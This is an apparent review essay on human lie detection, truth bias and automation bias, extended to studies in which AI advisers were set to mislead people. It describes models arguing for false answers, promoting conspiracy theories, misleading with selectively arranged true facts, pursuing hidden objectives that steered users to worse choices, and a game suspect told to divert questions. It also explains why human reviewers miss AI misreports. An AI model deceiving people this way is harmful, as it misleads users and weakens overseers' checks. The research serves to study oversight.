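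Experience may even do harm by making people overconfident. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an experiment in which trained people became more confident and less accurate than untrained people. When experienced detectives judged the same interviews, they were no more accurate than students, but they were more confident and more likely to take an honest person for a liar. Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studied facial expressions, partly blamed poor feedback. A detective who wrongly believes a suspect may never learn of the mistake.

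A few people may be unusually good at catching lies. Gary Bond (not the Bond of the meta-analysis) tested students and law enforcement personnel on videotaped statements by paroled felons. Two correctional officers scored over 80%, and when he tested them again they scored 90%. Luck is a poor explanation for the second score, although anyone who tests enough people will find a few who score high once by chance. The two officers also showed no bias towards judging statements true or false. Still, two people in the whole sample are no reason to expect expertise from a profession, and an organization that wanted such reviewers would have to find them by testing.

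### Asking questions and becoming suspicious

Levine and McCornack found that questioning a speaker tends to make people more trusting without making them more accurate. Researchers call this the probing effect. People are more likely to believe an answer if they have heard someone question the speaker than if they hear the identical answer alone.

People find the same answer more convincing when it follows a question. Perhaps an answer that follows a challenge seems to have passed a test, even if the challenge is a question like "Are you sure?", which a liar would answer the same way. Researchers first suspected that speakers notice the questioner's doubt and try harder to seem honest, but this can't explain why an identical answer becomes more convincing.

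Warning people about deception weakens their truth bias, but Levine explains that their overall accuracy stays roughly the same because they catch more lies and also doubt more truths. In the signal detection model, if a warning removed truth bias entirely and left d′ at 0.20, people would catch 54% of lies instead of 47%, and doubt 46% of truths instead of 39%. In the example of 1,000 reports, reviewers would find less than one additional false report on average and challenge about 70 more sound ones.

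Marielle Stel and her colleagues reported in 2020 that distrust can make people much worse at detecting lies. They had people either squint, which goes with distrust, or widen their eyes, which goes with trust. The trusting group rated liars as more deceitful than truth-tellers, while the distrustful group rated truth-tellers as more deceitful, by 0.89 standard deviations in one study and 2.09 in another. The researchers attributed this partly to distrustful people relying more on false beliefs about how liars behave.

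Levine doubts that looking for useless cues explains accuracy far below chance. He argues that it should bring accuracy down to chance, and could push it much lower only if the cues pointed strongly the wrong way. Most of these cues are unrelated to whether someone is lying. He suggests that the experiments happened to use unusual speakers, because results can swing in either direction when there are only a few speakers.

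Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, answer that distrust is not the same as suspicion. Suspicious people are unsure of someone's motives, whereas distrustful people expect the motives to be bad. Everyone in the experiments knew they would be judging honesty, so both groups were already somewhat suspicious, and the squinting added distrust. Stel and van Dijk also name a cue that leads people to the wrong answer. People think liars move their hands more, but research suggests they move them less, and 27.8% of the participants mentioned hand movements. Levine cites his 2005 experiment, which taught people bogus cues, as showing that wrong cues don't push accuracy below chance, but Stel and van Dijk cite it as an example of accuracy below chance.

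The hand movements seem too minor to reverse people's judgments so completely, and Stel and van Dijk themselves claim that false beliefs explain only part of the effect. Levine's explanation is also incomplete, because both groups presumably watched the same speakers, and an odd selection of speakers would not then explain by itself why squinting made such a difference. Until someone repeats the experiment with many more speakers, the safer conclusion is that suspicion mainly changes how many people get accused. Stel and van Dijk are right, however, that studies of suspicion don't all agree, and several found little or no effect.

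People who make few accusations can still tell lies from truths much better than usual when they have something to check reports against. In one experiment in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, participants played a game in which they could compare another player's reports with what was statistically likely. They identified only 36% of the lies, fewer than the judges in the meta-analysis, but wrongly suspected a lie on just 15% of trials. Their average d′ was 0.77, more than three times the usual figure. Participants who paid more attention to unlikely outcomes did better.

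### Whether laboratory lies are too unrealistic

Critics of these experiments have long complained that the lies are trivial. A student who invents a holiday for a psychologist has nothing to lose, and so may not show the fear or guilt that would give away a serious liar. Researchers have responded by studying murderers' lies, lies between lovers and lies under police interrogation. Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy in such studies is still within a few points of 50%. After adjusting for other differences between experiments, they found that accuracy was 53% both when speakers had an incentive to be convincing and when they had none. But in a smaller set of experiments that varied the incentive directly, motivated liars were slightly easier to catch.

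Paying viewers to spot lies doesn't help much either. In an experiment in *Why Don't People Lie More*, students recorded 200 videos about news events, half of them true, and earned money for being believed. Viewers earned money for judging correctly but were still not much better than chance. The students overestimated how easy their lies were to spot, expecting viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones.

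More realistic interviews can strengthen truth bias. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, 217 native Arabic speakers each judged one interviewee. They judged 66% of the interviewees honest, and were right about 79% of the truth-tellers and 47% of the liars. Their accuracy on lies was the same as in the meta-analysis, but their accuracy on truths was much higher.

ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), in *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, defend ordinary people's abilities in another way. They argue that people register lies in reactions outside their awareness, such as bodily responses, and that these reactions influence conscious judgments when missing a lie would be dangerous or when accusing someone would cost little. Levine takes the opposite view and calls the human unconscious "a believer". Even if ten Brinke and colleagues are right, an unconscious reaction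 is of little use to a reviewer who goes on to approve the report. The meta-analysis left out indirect measures of this kind, so it can't settle whether such reactions exist, but its results for serious lies are hard to square with the idea that danger makes people good at conscious detection.

Experiments also use simplified lies. *Examining embedded lies through computational text analysis* (Loconte and Kleinberg, 2025) notes that researchers usually treat a statement as wholly true or wholly false, whereas real statements often mix truth and falsehood. A single false sentence in an honest account may be harder to notice than an invented story, but experiments on whole statements can't measure the difference.

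The most serious limitation is that the judges have to decide at once, about a stranger, without knowing what the speaker stands to gain and without being able to check anything. Bond and DePaulo acknowledge this. The 54% figure is good evidence of how well people judge a statement from the speaker's words and behavior, but it provides little evidence of how well they do when they have other information.

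### What helps people find out

Even a little background knowledge makes people's judgments much more accurate. *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 2021) describes eight experiments by Pete Blair, Levine and a colleague. Judges who could see only how the speakers behaved were right 57% of the time, while those who also knew something about the situation were right 75% of the time. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) reports a similar result for familiarity. Students who watched interviews were generally close to chance, but were right 69% of the time when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus.

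The judges did better because they could compare what speakers said with what they already knew. Someone who has never seen the campus can only judge whether a story sounds plausible and consistent, and a competent liar can make sure it does. It is harder to make a lie agree with facts the listener knows and the liar doesn't.

Information about motives can help even more. *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment mentioned in the previous section. People who could only watch the speakers were 51% accurate, and people who knew only the speakers' incentives were 97% accurate. People who had both kinds of information were less accurate than those who knew only the incentives, apparently because watching the speakers distracted them from better evidence. The 97% figure depends on the experiment's incentives, which nearly always determined who lied. Many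 people who could profit from a lie don't tell one, so a judge who treated every motive as proof would accuse many honest people.

The right questions can also help people catch lies. Levine distinguishes merely hearing someone questioned, which produces the probing effect, from strategic questioning, which uses knowledge of the situation to get answers that a liar and an honest person would give differently. An interviewer might ask for a detail that only someone who was there would know, or for the name of a person who could confirm the story. On this view, expertise means knowing how to draw out useful information and has little to do with reading faces. Social Science Space also reports Levine's warning that bad questioning can make honest people nervous.

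Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch lies by watching the liar. In a 2002 study, Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had discovered and how they had discovered it. Most had learned the truth from someone else, physical evidence, something they already knew or a confession, often days or months later. Sánchez and colleagues cite a combined analysis of four such studies, in which 82% of the clues people reported had nothing to do with the liar's behavior, although one later study did not find this pattern. When researchers asked one group how lies can be detected, most answers were about behavior, but when they asked the same people how they had actually detected one, most answers were about other evidence.

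People might remember dramatic discoveries of lies better than ordinary ones, so Sánchez and colleagues ran a diary study. For ten weeks, 25 students filled in a survey whenever they believed they had discovered a lie, and they reported 67 discoveries. They had suspected nothing beforehand in 61% of cases. In these unexpected discoveries, 83% of the clues were unrelated to the liar's behavior, most often physical evidence or a conflict with something the student knew.

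When the students did suspect a lie, about a third of their strategies involved watching or listening for signs of lying, and about half involved looking for other information. Of the 19 strategies they named as the most useful, 14 involved looking for other information and only 4 involved watching or listening for signs. The students discovered 43% of the lies within ten minutes, so discovery was often quicker than the earlier studies suggest.

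The diary study can't show what share of lies people catch in everyday life, because nobody can report a lie that they still believe. The students were also the only judges of whether they had discovered a lie, and some of their suspicions may have been wrong. The study does suggest that people mostly discover lies through evidence that the liar failed to control, and often without looking for it.

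## Whether people notice when an AI misleads them

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much outside evidence matters when the speaker is an AI. In four experiments, people discussed questions with an adviser that was sometimes, always or never right. They learned to discount a bad AI adviser only when they found out the right answers afterwards.

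### Advisers that are always wrong

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with the adviser by text, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since retired. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up.

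The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer all four times, a mixed one did so twice, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many participants changed their answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those with a helpful adviser switched to its answer, compared with 80% for a mixed adviser and 61% for an unhelpful one. When a question has only two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, and here students could have used it by keeping their own answer. However, the researchers had chosen the question each student was least sure about, and estimated that about 40% would have switched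 by chance.

The adviser's fifth answer was true for some students and false for others. Jones and colleagues preregistered the prediction that the adviser would be more persuasive when it argued for the truth. However, 76% of students given a true answer accepted it, compared with 82% of those given a false one, a difference that could easily be chance. If we count keeping one's own answer as a rejection, the hit rate (rejecting a false answer) was 18% and the false-alarm rate (rejecting a true one) was 24%. The resulting d′ of about −0.21 and c of about 0.81 indicate that students leaned heavily towards acceptance and showed no ability to tell false answers from true ones.

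The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who never saw the right answers. They switched 90% of the time for a helpful adviser, 88% for a mixed one and 89% for an unhelpful one. Yet they noticed some difference, because they rated the helpful adviser as wrong less often than the others. Similarly, students in the first experiment rated the unhelpful adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most still took its answer. Asking reviewers how much they trust an AI is therefore a poor way to find out how often they will follow it.

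The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to see the right answers or not. It also made the adviser's job harder, because the fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students the adviser talked out of a correct answer.

| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
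|---|---|---|
| **Students saw the right answers** | 67% | 21% |
| **Students did not see them** | 38% | 48% |

People couldn't tell whether they had a good or a bad adviser. The difference between 38% and 48% is not statistically significant, so there is no reason to think that they prefer a bad one.

Feedback cut the share of students who followed the always-wrong adviser from 48% to 21%. But the helpful adviser, after four right answers, was wrong on the last question, and 67% of students with feedback followed it, compared with 38% of those without. Students who had confirmed that its earlier answers were right were easier to mislead. A reviewer who checks an AI's routine reports and finds them all sound could also be easier to mislead when the AI first misreports something important.

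### Human and AI advisers compared

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. Everyone saw the right answers, and nobody learned beforehand whether their adviser was a person. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser supported what the participant already thought, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65%. In first conversations where the participant and adviser disagreed, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the human 50%.

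In the fifth conversation, advisers argued for true and false answers about equally often, so we can work out both kinds of error.

| Adviser | False answers rejected | True answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37% | 22% | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Another participant | 67% | 35% | 0.83 | −0.03 |

People leaned towards accepting what the AI argued but showed no such leaning with human advisers. They also seem to have been better at telling when a human was wrong than when the AI was, but this difference was not statistically significant. Human advisers were least convincing when they had to argue for a false answer they had earlier rejected, and succeeded in only 26% of those conversations.

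The content of the AI's messages may matter more than the fact that an AI wrote them. The human advisers often knew little about the subject, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Participants who mistook their human adviser for an AI were persuaded about as often as those who didn't, so the results don't show that people simply prefer machines.

When Jones and colleagues pooled the four experiments, they found that an AI's true arguments beat its false ones by about 17 percentage points among people who had been 90% confident, and by about one point among people who had been 50% confident. Confidence is an unreliable protection, though, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who called themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder.

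Participants could not tell why a bad adviser was wrong, either. In the first experiment, they rated the likelihood that the unhelpful adviser had made honest errors at 5.7 out of 7 on average, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. They had little to go on, since a confused adviser might have written much the same messages. But the distinction affects what a reviewer should do next. If an AI has made a mistake, asking it to explain its reasoning may help to find the error, whereas an AI that is trying to mislead could use the explanation to do so.

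The experiments have limits that probably matter for professional reviewers. Participants weren't paid for correct answers, most were students, and five short conversations gave them little time to get to know the advisers. The advisers also argued for falsehoods because the researchers told them to, and an AI that makes accidental errors might be more or less convincing.

### Players who knew that an AI might lie

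Jones and colleagues had told participants that the adviser might not always be correct. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) gave a much plainer warning. Visitors to an Italian science festival played a detective game in which they questioned two AI suspects, knowing that exactly one had permission to lie. In one story, somebody had used the festival's email account to insult the organizers, and the suspects were two chatbots that handled the festival's communications. Players could ask each suspect up to four questions before deciding which to shut down. Both suspects ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and neither saw the other's conversation.

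Over three days, players finished 415 games and picked the right suspect in 235 of them (56.6%). This is close to the 54% average for human speakers, but players compared two suspects instead of judging one speaker at a time. Assuming that players had no general preference for the first or the second suspect, d′ for a choice between two is √2 × z(share correct), or about 0.24. This is the same as Bond and DePaulo's average for people judging strangers. Players could ask their own questions and knew that one suspect might lie, but they were apparently no more sensitive than people who only watch somebody talk.

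Truth bias can't explain this result. Players who were inclined to believe both suspects still had to accuse one of them, so a general tendency to believe could not lower their scores. The players were also not in a truth-default state, since the game was about finding a liar. Their problem was sensitivity, because they were looking for deception but didn't know how to recognize it. This is much like the earlier experiments, in which a warning made people more suspicious but not more accurate.

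Players' methods of questioning didn't help much. In 65% of games, players asked both suspects largely the same questions, which made no significant difference to their accuracy. Players who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time. Players accused a suspect outright in 37% of games and were right in 50.6% of those, compared with 60.2% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, but it would fit the probing effect, because an accusation lets a liar make a convincing denial.

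Asking about specific facts didn't help either. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) cites studies in which structured interviewing methods, such as the strategic use of evidence, brought human accuracy to around 70%, but those methods work best when the questioner has some evidence. RogueAI's players had only a short case file that both suspects also knew, and they could not check an alibi against a server log.

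The suspect with permission to lie did write differently from the truthful one. It used hedging words such as "perhaps" in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the truthful suspect. It also questioned the player about three times as often, and its answers were slightly shorter. Candussio and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these features, and it identified the liar in 75.6% of games. Choosing the suspect that used fewer words would have been right 60.8% of the time.

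However, the comparison with the players is uneven. The model learned from hundreds of games in which the researchers had already marked the liar, while a festival visitor might see only one game and learn who the liar was afterwards. Even the rule about fewer words only works for someone who already knows that this liar used fewer words. The 75.6% is good evidence that the answers contained useful clues, but it doesn't mean that an attentive newcomer should have found them.

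The clues may also have come partly from the instructions. In all three stories, the researchers told the deceptive suspect to divert the conversation if the player asked about the crucial moment, and turning a question back on the player is an obvious way to do that. The truthful suspect sometimes had an innocent secret. In a story about stolen bank passwords, it was embarrassed about having been switched off for an hour and would mention this only if the player asked about that time. Players who saw evasiveness as a sign of guilt could reasonably have misjudged the truthful suspect. A model with different instructions might not hedge at all, so reviewers should not use hedging as a test for lies.

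A public game also gives researchers little control. Candussio and colleagues did not know how much experience players had with chatbots, and players risked nothing by guessing wrong. Many stopped early, and only 39% of games used all the questions. All the games were in Italian and used one model. The results for individual stories ranged from 46.7% to 59.9%, although that spread could be due to chance. With so few stories, one easy or difficult story could noticeably move the average.

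### Conspiracy theories and false headlines

An AI can also mislead people about topics they have already encountered. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated how likely it was to be true, and then discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it.

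In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.7 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The difference between the sizes of these effects was not significant. The standard version had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. But in the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard arguments in favor.

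People showed few signs of noticing that their source was unreliable. They rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as no more biased than the one that argued against them, and they judged its arguments to be stronger. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to the promoting AI. One reason may be that participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the promoting AI encouraged them while the other contradicted them.

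In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed the model to use only accurate information. This cut the average rise in belief to 4.8 points, while arguments against the theories worked nearly as well as before. The model declined to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and even when it did argue for it, the effect was 67% smaller than in the second experiment.

The remaining effect, like the silent omissions in the file-review experiment, is a problem for anyone who checks an AI's claims one at a time. In the third experiment, a fact-checking model rated the claims supporting conspiracy theories 90 out of 100 for accuracy and the claims against them 91. The AI apparently misled people with true facts, by leaving out context or placing facts together so that they suggested a false conclusion.

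Participants changed their minds readily once someone else pointed out the deception. After the main conversation, the researchers told them that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to below where it had started. However, some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, and nobody measured how long the change lasted.

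In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of an AI's verdict from the effect of its explanation. In their experiment at MIT, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then said each headline was true or false, and people could change their rating. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also read an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

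A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, so the verdict accounted for most of the change in belief.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This does not necessarily mean that lies are more persuasive, because readers may already lean towards the right answer. An honest explanation would then leave little to change, while a deceptive one could move their ratings much further. Comparing verdicts with and without explanations avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that false reasons persuade.

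An AI can mislead people about what to choose as well as what to believe. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that people would choose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, although they still rated the advisers as helpful. The share of people choosing the worse option rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% would have chosen it anyway, a fivefold increase in the odds would bring the share to about 56%.

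### Whether the truth-default is the cause

All of this is good evidence that people often accept false claims from an AI. Levine's truth-default theory is one possible explanation, and *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to ChatGPT. The paper's survey covered 220 users who had already noticed false, outdated or oversimplified answers. Of these, 54.1% kept using ChatGPT, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped. Only 8.6% always checked its answers. A truth-default could explain these figures, but so could people deciding that an imperfect tool is worth using.

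None of these studies tested whether people were defaulting to truth. They mostly measured whether people agreed with a message, not whether they considered that it might be dishonest. Several also disturbed any truth-default by alerting participants to deception beforehand. RogueAI's players knew about the liar, and Jones and colleagues' consent form mentioned that the study would involve some deception. Costello and colleagues' participants had no such warning before the main conversation, so a truth-default could more easily explain their results, but other explanations would fit too.

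One possible explanation for why people change their minds is that they respond to the AI's arguments. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, 42% of students who had a conversation with the AI changed their minds, compared with 17% of those who saw only a line giving its answer. False explanations of false headlines also had less effect when they did not logically support the verdict, so readers were paying some attention to the reasoning. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarizes a further experiment, with nearly 1,000 people, in which an AI's arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether participants thought they came from a person or a machine. But arguments can't be the whole explanation, because verdicts without any argument also changed many people's ratings of headlines.

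Lack of knowledge must play some part. Without feedback, 89% of students switched to the AI's answer on the questions they were least sure about, and 44% switched on the ones they had answered correctly with the most confidence. The two figures come from different experiments, but the gap is large. In the headline study, people who rated their own knowledge higher believed false headlines slightly more when the AI explained them deceptively. People are poor judges of their own knowledge, though, so this is weak evidence against lack of knowledge as an explanation. A more serious objection is that someone who knows nothing about a question should be indifferent between two answers, so lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain why 89% switched to the AI's.

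That reason could be sensible trust. Most people who use chatbots have found them right more often than not. If you expect an AI to be right 80% of the time and your own guess is no better than a coin toss, it makes sense to take its answer, even though it will sometimes mislead you. Street's account of human lie detection would predict much the same. It fits both the high rates of acceptance in people's first conversations and the fall in acceptance once they saw that an adviser was unreliable. In the headline study, people who trusted AI more were also more influenced by bare verdicts, but they rated their trust afterwards and may have based the rating partly on how convincing the AI had been.

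Sensible trust doesn't easily explain why some students followed an adviser after seeing it fail four times in a row. If its errors were independent, an adviser that is right 80% of the time would get all four questions wrong in only about one in 600 sets of four. The truth-default doesn't explain their behavior well either, since four exposed errors should make people suspicious. The students may have found the fifth argument convincing on its own merits and been too unsure of the answer to resist it.

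These causes can operate together, and I doubt any one of them explains every result. Persuasion by argument is the best-supported explanation for the third experiment, where students gave up correct answers they had been sure of. Trust in the source seems more likely for verdicts about headlines given without an argument. The truth-default remains plausible in everyday use, where nobody has warned people or asked them to judge anything, but these experiments provide little direct evidence for it.

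### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To find out which cause matters most, researchers would have to vary each one independently. They could start with practice questions that let participants learn how often an AI is wrong, which would be 10% of the time for some people and 40% for others, and then give them a mixture of true and false answers from it. They would also randomly vary three other things: whether the AI argued for its answer, whether participants had just studied material that would let them check it, and whether they were reminded before deciding that the AI might be misleading them.

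Participants would know that the reminders appeared at random, so a reminder would give no information about a particular answer. Participants who were already considering the AI's reliability should ignore it, but those who had not thought about deception might become more careful.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Truth-default | The reminder lowers acceptance, although it adds no information |
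| Persuasion by argument | People accept more false answers when the AI argues for them |
| Low prior knowledge | Studying the material lowers acceptance of false answers but not of true ones |
| Reasonable trust | Acceptance follows the error rate from the practice questions, and the reminder makes no difference |

A separate group could list their thoughts before anyone mentioned honesty, as in Clare's experiment with human speakers. If hardly anyone wrote that the AI might be misleading them, that would be more direct evidence of a truth-default than any rate of agreement. This group should get no reminder, and the AI should preferably make few errors, because exposed mistakes could make people suspicious.

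The experiment would be large but feasible. Testing the four factors at two levels each would take 16 groups, twice as many as in Jones and colleagues' third experiment, which had between 39 and 61 people per group. The new experiment would need larger groups than those to detect whether the factors strengthen one another, for example whether a reminder works only for people who have studied the material.

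Researchers should also report how often people rejected true answers. If a reminder made people reject more true answers as well as more false ones, that would support the truth-default as an explanation, because the reminder would have changed their threshold for accepting an answer without giving them new information.

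## Whether automation bias adds to truth bias

In most of the experiments above, people had only the AI's messages to help them decide whether to believe it. Many reviewers can also open the transcript, run the code or look up the cited study. Automation bias is one reason they might not. It produces commission errors, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, and omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a programmer who relies on an AI to review code makes a commission error by removing a working line that the AI wrongly flagged as a bug, and an omission error by overlooking a bug that the AI did not flag.

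### Following the computer in a cockpit

In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka, with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, published an experiment that compared people working with and without an automated aid. As Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the other instruments were always right.

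Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The instruments in front of them showed that the six instructions were wrong, but students with the aid still followed an average of 3.92 of them (65%), and only one student followed none.

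Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Anyone who looked only at these totals would recommend the aid, perhaps rightly, but would not notice that students did much worse with it than without it on the events it got wrong.

Students underestimated the aid's accuracy, so too much faith in it does not explain these errors very well. On average, they thought about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (r = 0.66). Aviation Today (2000) reports other explanations from Skitka, including that people like to save effort and treat computers as authorities.

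Trained pilots made the same kind of mistake. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of fire to look for. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Since the pilots knew the rule but didn't follow it, asking reviewers how they check an AI's work may reveal little about what they do.

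Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explain such errors in terms of attention. They found that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Skitka's students had to steer constantly, and each look at a gauge took attention away from the joystick. When an aid is nearly always right, people can skip most checks without harm, and they get no signal showing which check they should have made.

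Skitka also tested whether people who follow wrong instructions fail to look at other evidence, or see it and dismiss it. Across three further studies, 200 students imagined that a computer and a set of gauges gave conflicting information about a problem in a plane, a car or a nuclear power plant. They knew what both sources indicated and how reliable each one was. The students showed no overall preference for the computer, and in the plane scenario they usually chose the more reliable source. Skitka concludes that people in the flight simulator had mostly failed to check the other evidence.

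This evidence is indirect, since choosing on paper is easier than choosing while steering. In the car and power plant scenarios, students also tended to prefer acting to doing nothing. The simulator's aid always recommended action, so some of the commission errors may have come from this preference rather than from trust in a computer.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, because researchers can compare a physician's answer with a known diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms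 correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

That system gave only a category for each image. Language models can also give reasons for their answers, and physicians can choose when to consult them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

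Physicians offered error-free ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. The gap was probably larger among physicians who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

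Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so good advice to the first group could explain part of the gap. But wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations made participants less accurate than they were without AI.

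Physicians sometimes reject a language model's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them a language model's answers with cited sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer before giving their own final one. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they did not adopt its answer 35.7% of the time.

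If we count refusing the model's answer as a rejection, these rates give a d′ of about 0.74 and a c very close to zero. The physicians could tell good advice from bad to some extent, and they did not lean towards accepting the model's advice. But they had already committed to a different answer in all of these cases, which may have made them less willing to change it.

Physicians who had been right resisted a wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of its sources supported it, but in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted an answer may have judged its sources more harshly. Still, the researchers made the physicians look at the evidence, and a citation that seemed to fit could mislead them anyway. Chanda and colleagues therefore distinguish this pattern from automation bias, which they would expect to make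 physicians accept good and bad advice alike.

Evidence from ordinary practice is scarcer and more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assessments with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the physicians were not copying from the chatbot. But this analysis did not test how they responded to planted errors, and physicians who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result as physicians who checked its work carefully.

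### Believing a report and checking it

Truth bias affects whether a reviewer believes a message, while automation bias affects whether the reviewer checks it. People can have either one without the other. An auditor may believe everything a client says and still ask for receipts because the firm requires them. The students in Skitka's experiment thought that nearly one in five of the aid's instructions was wrong, yet they often followed them without looking at the gauges. Automation bias also includes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid didn't report it. In those cases they have no message to believe, unless they take the aid's silence to mean that all is well.

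A simple formula shows how the two biases can interact:

chance of catching an error = P(check) × P(catch if checked) + P(no check) × P(catch unaided)

P(check) is the chance that a reviewer consults evidence outside a false report, such as the transcript. P(catch unaided) is the chance that the reviewer rejects the report just from reading it. Automation bias lowers P(check), and truth bias lowers P(catch unaided). All the numbers in the table are invented.

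| Reviewer | P(check) | P(catch if checked) | P(catch unaided) | Chance of catching an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bias | 80% | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Truth bias only | 80% | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| Automation bias only | 30% | 90% | 50% | 62% |
| Both biases | 30% | 90% | 20% | 41% |
| Truth bias, but always checks | 100% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Both biases, and checks add nothing | 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

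Truth bias alone lowers the chance of catching an error by 6 percentage points and automation bias alone lowers it by 20, but together they lower it by 41. Truth bias has an effect only when the reviewer doesn't check, so its effect is P(no check) multiplied by the fall in P(catch unaided). That is 0.2 × 30, or 6 points, for a reviewer who skips 20% of checks, and 21 points for one who skips 70%.

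The last two rows show how one bias can make the other irrelevant. If a reviewer always checks and accepts what the check reveals, it doesn't matter how believable the report was. Automation bias doesn't matter if checking catches no additional errors. For example, a reviewer whose only check is to ask the AI whether it is sure might catch 20% of errors with or without asking, so asking more often would not help.

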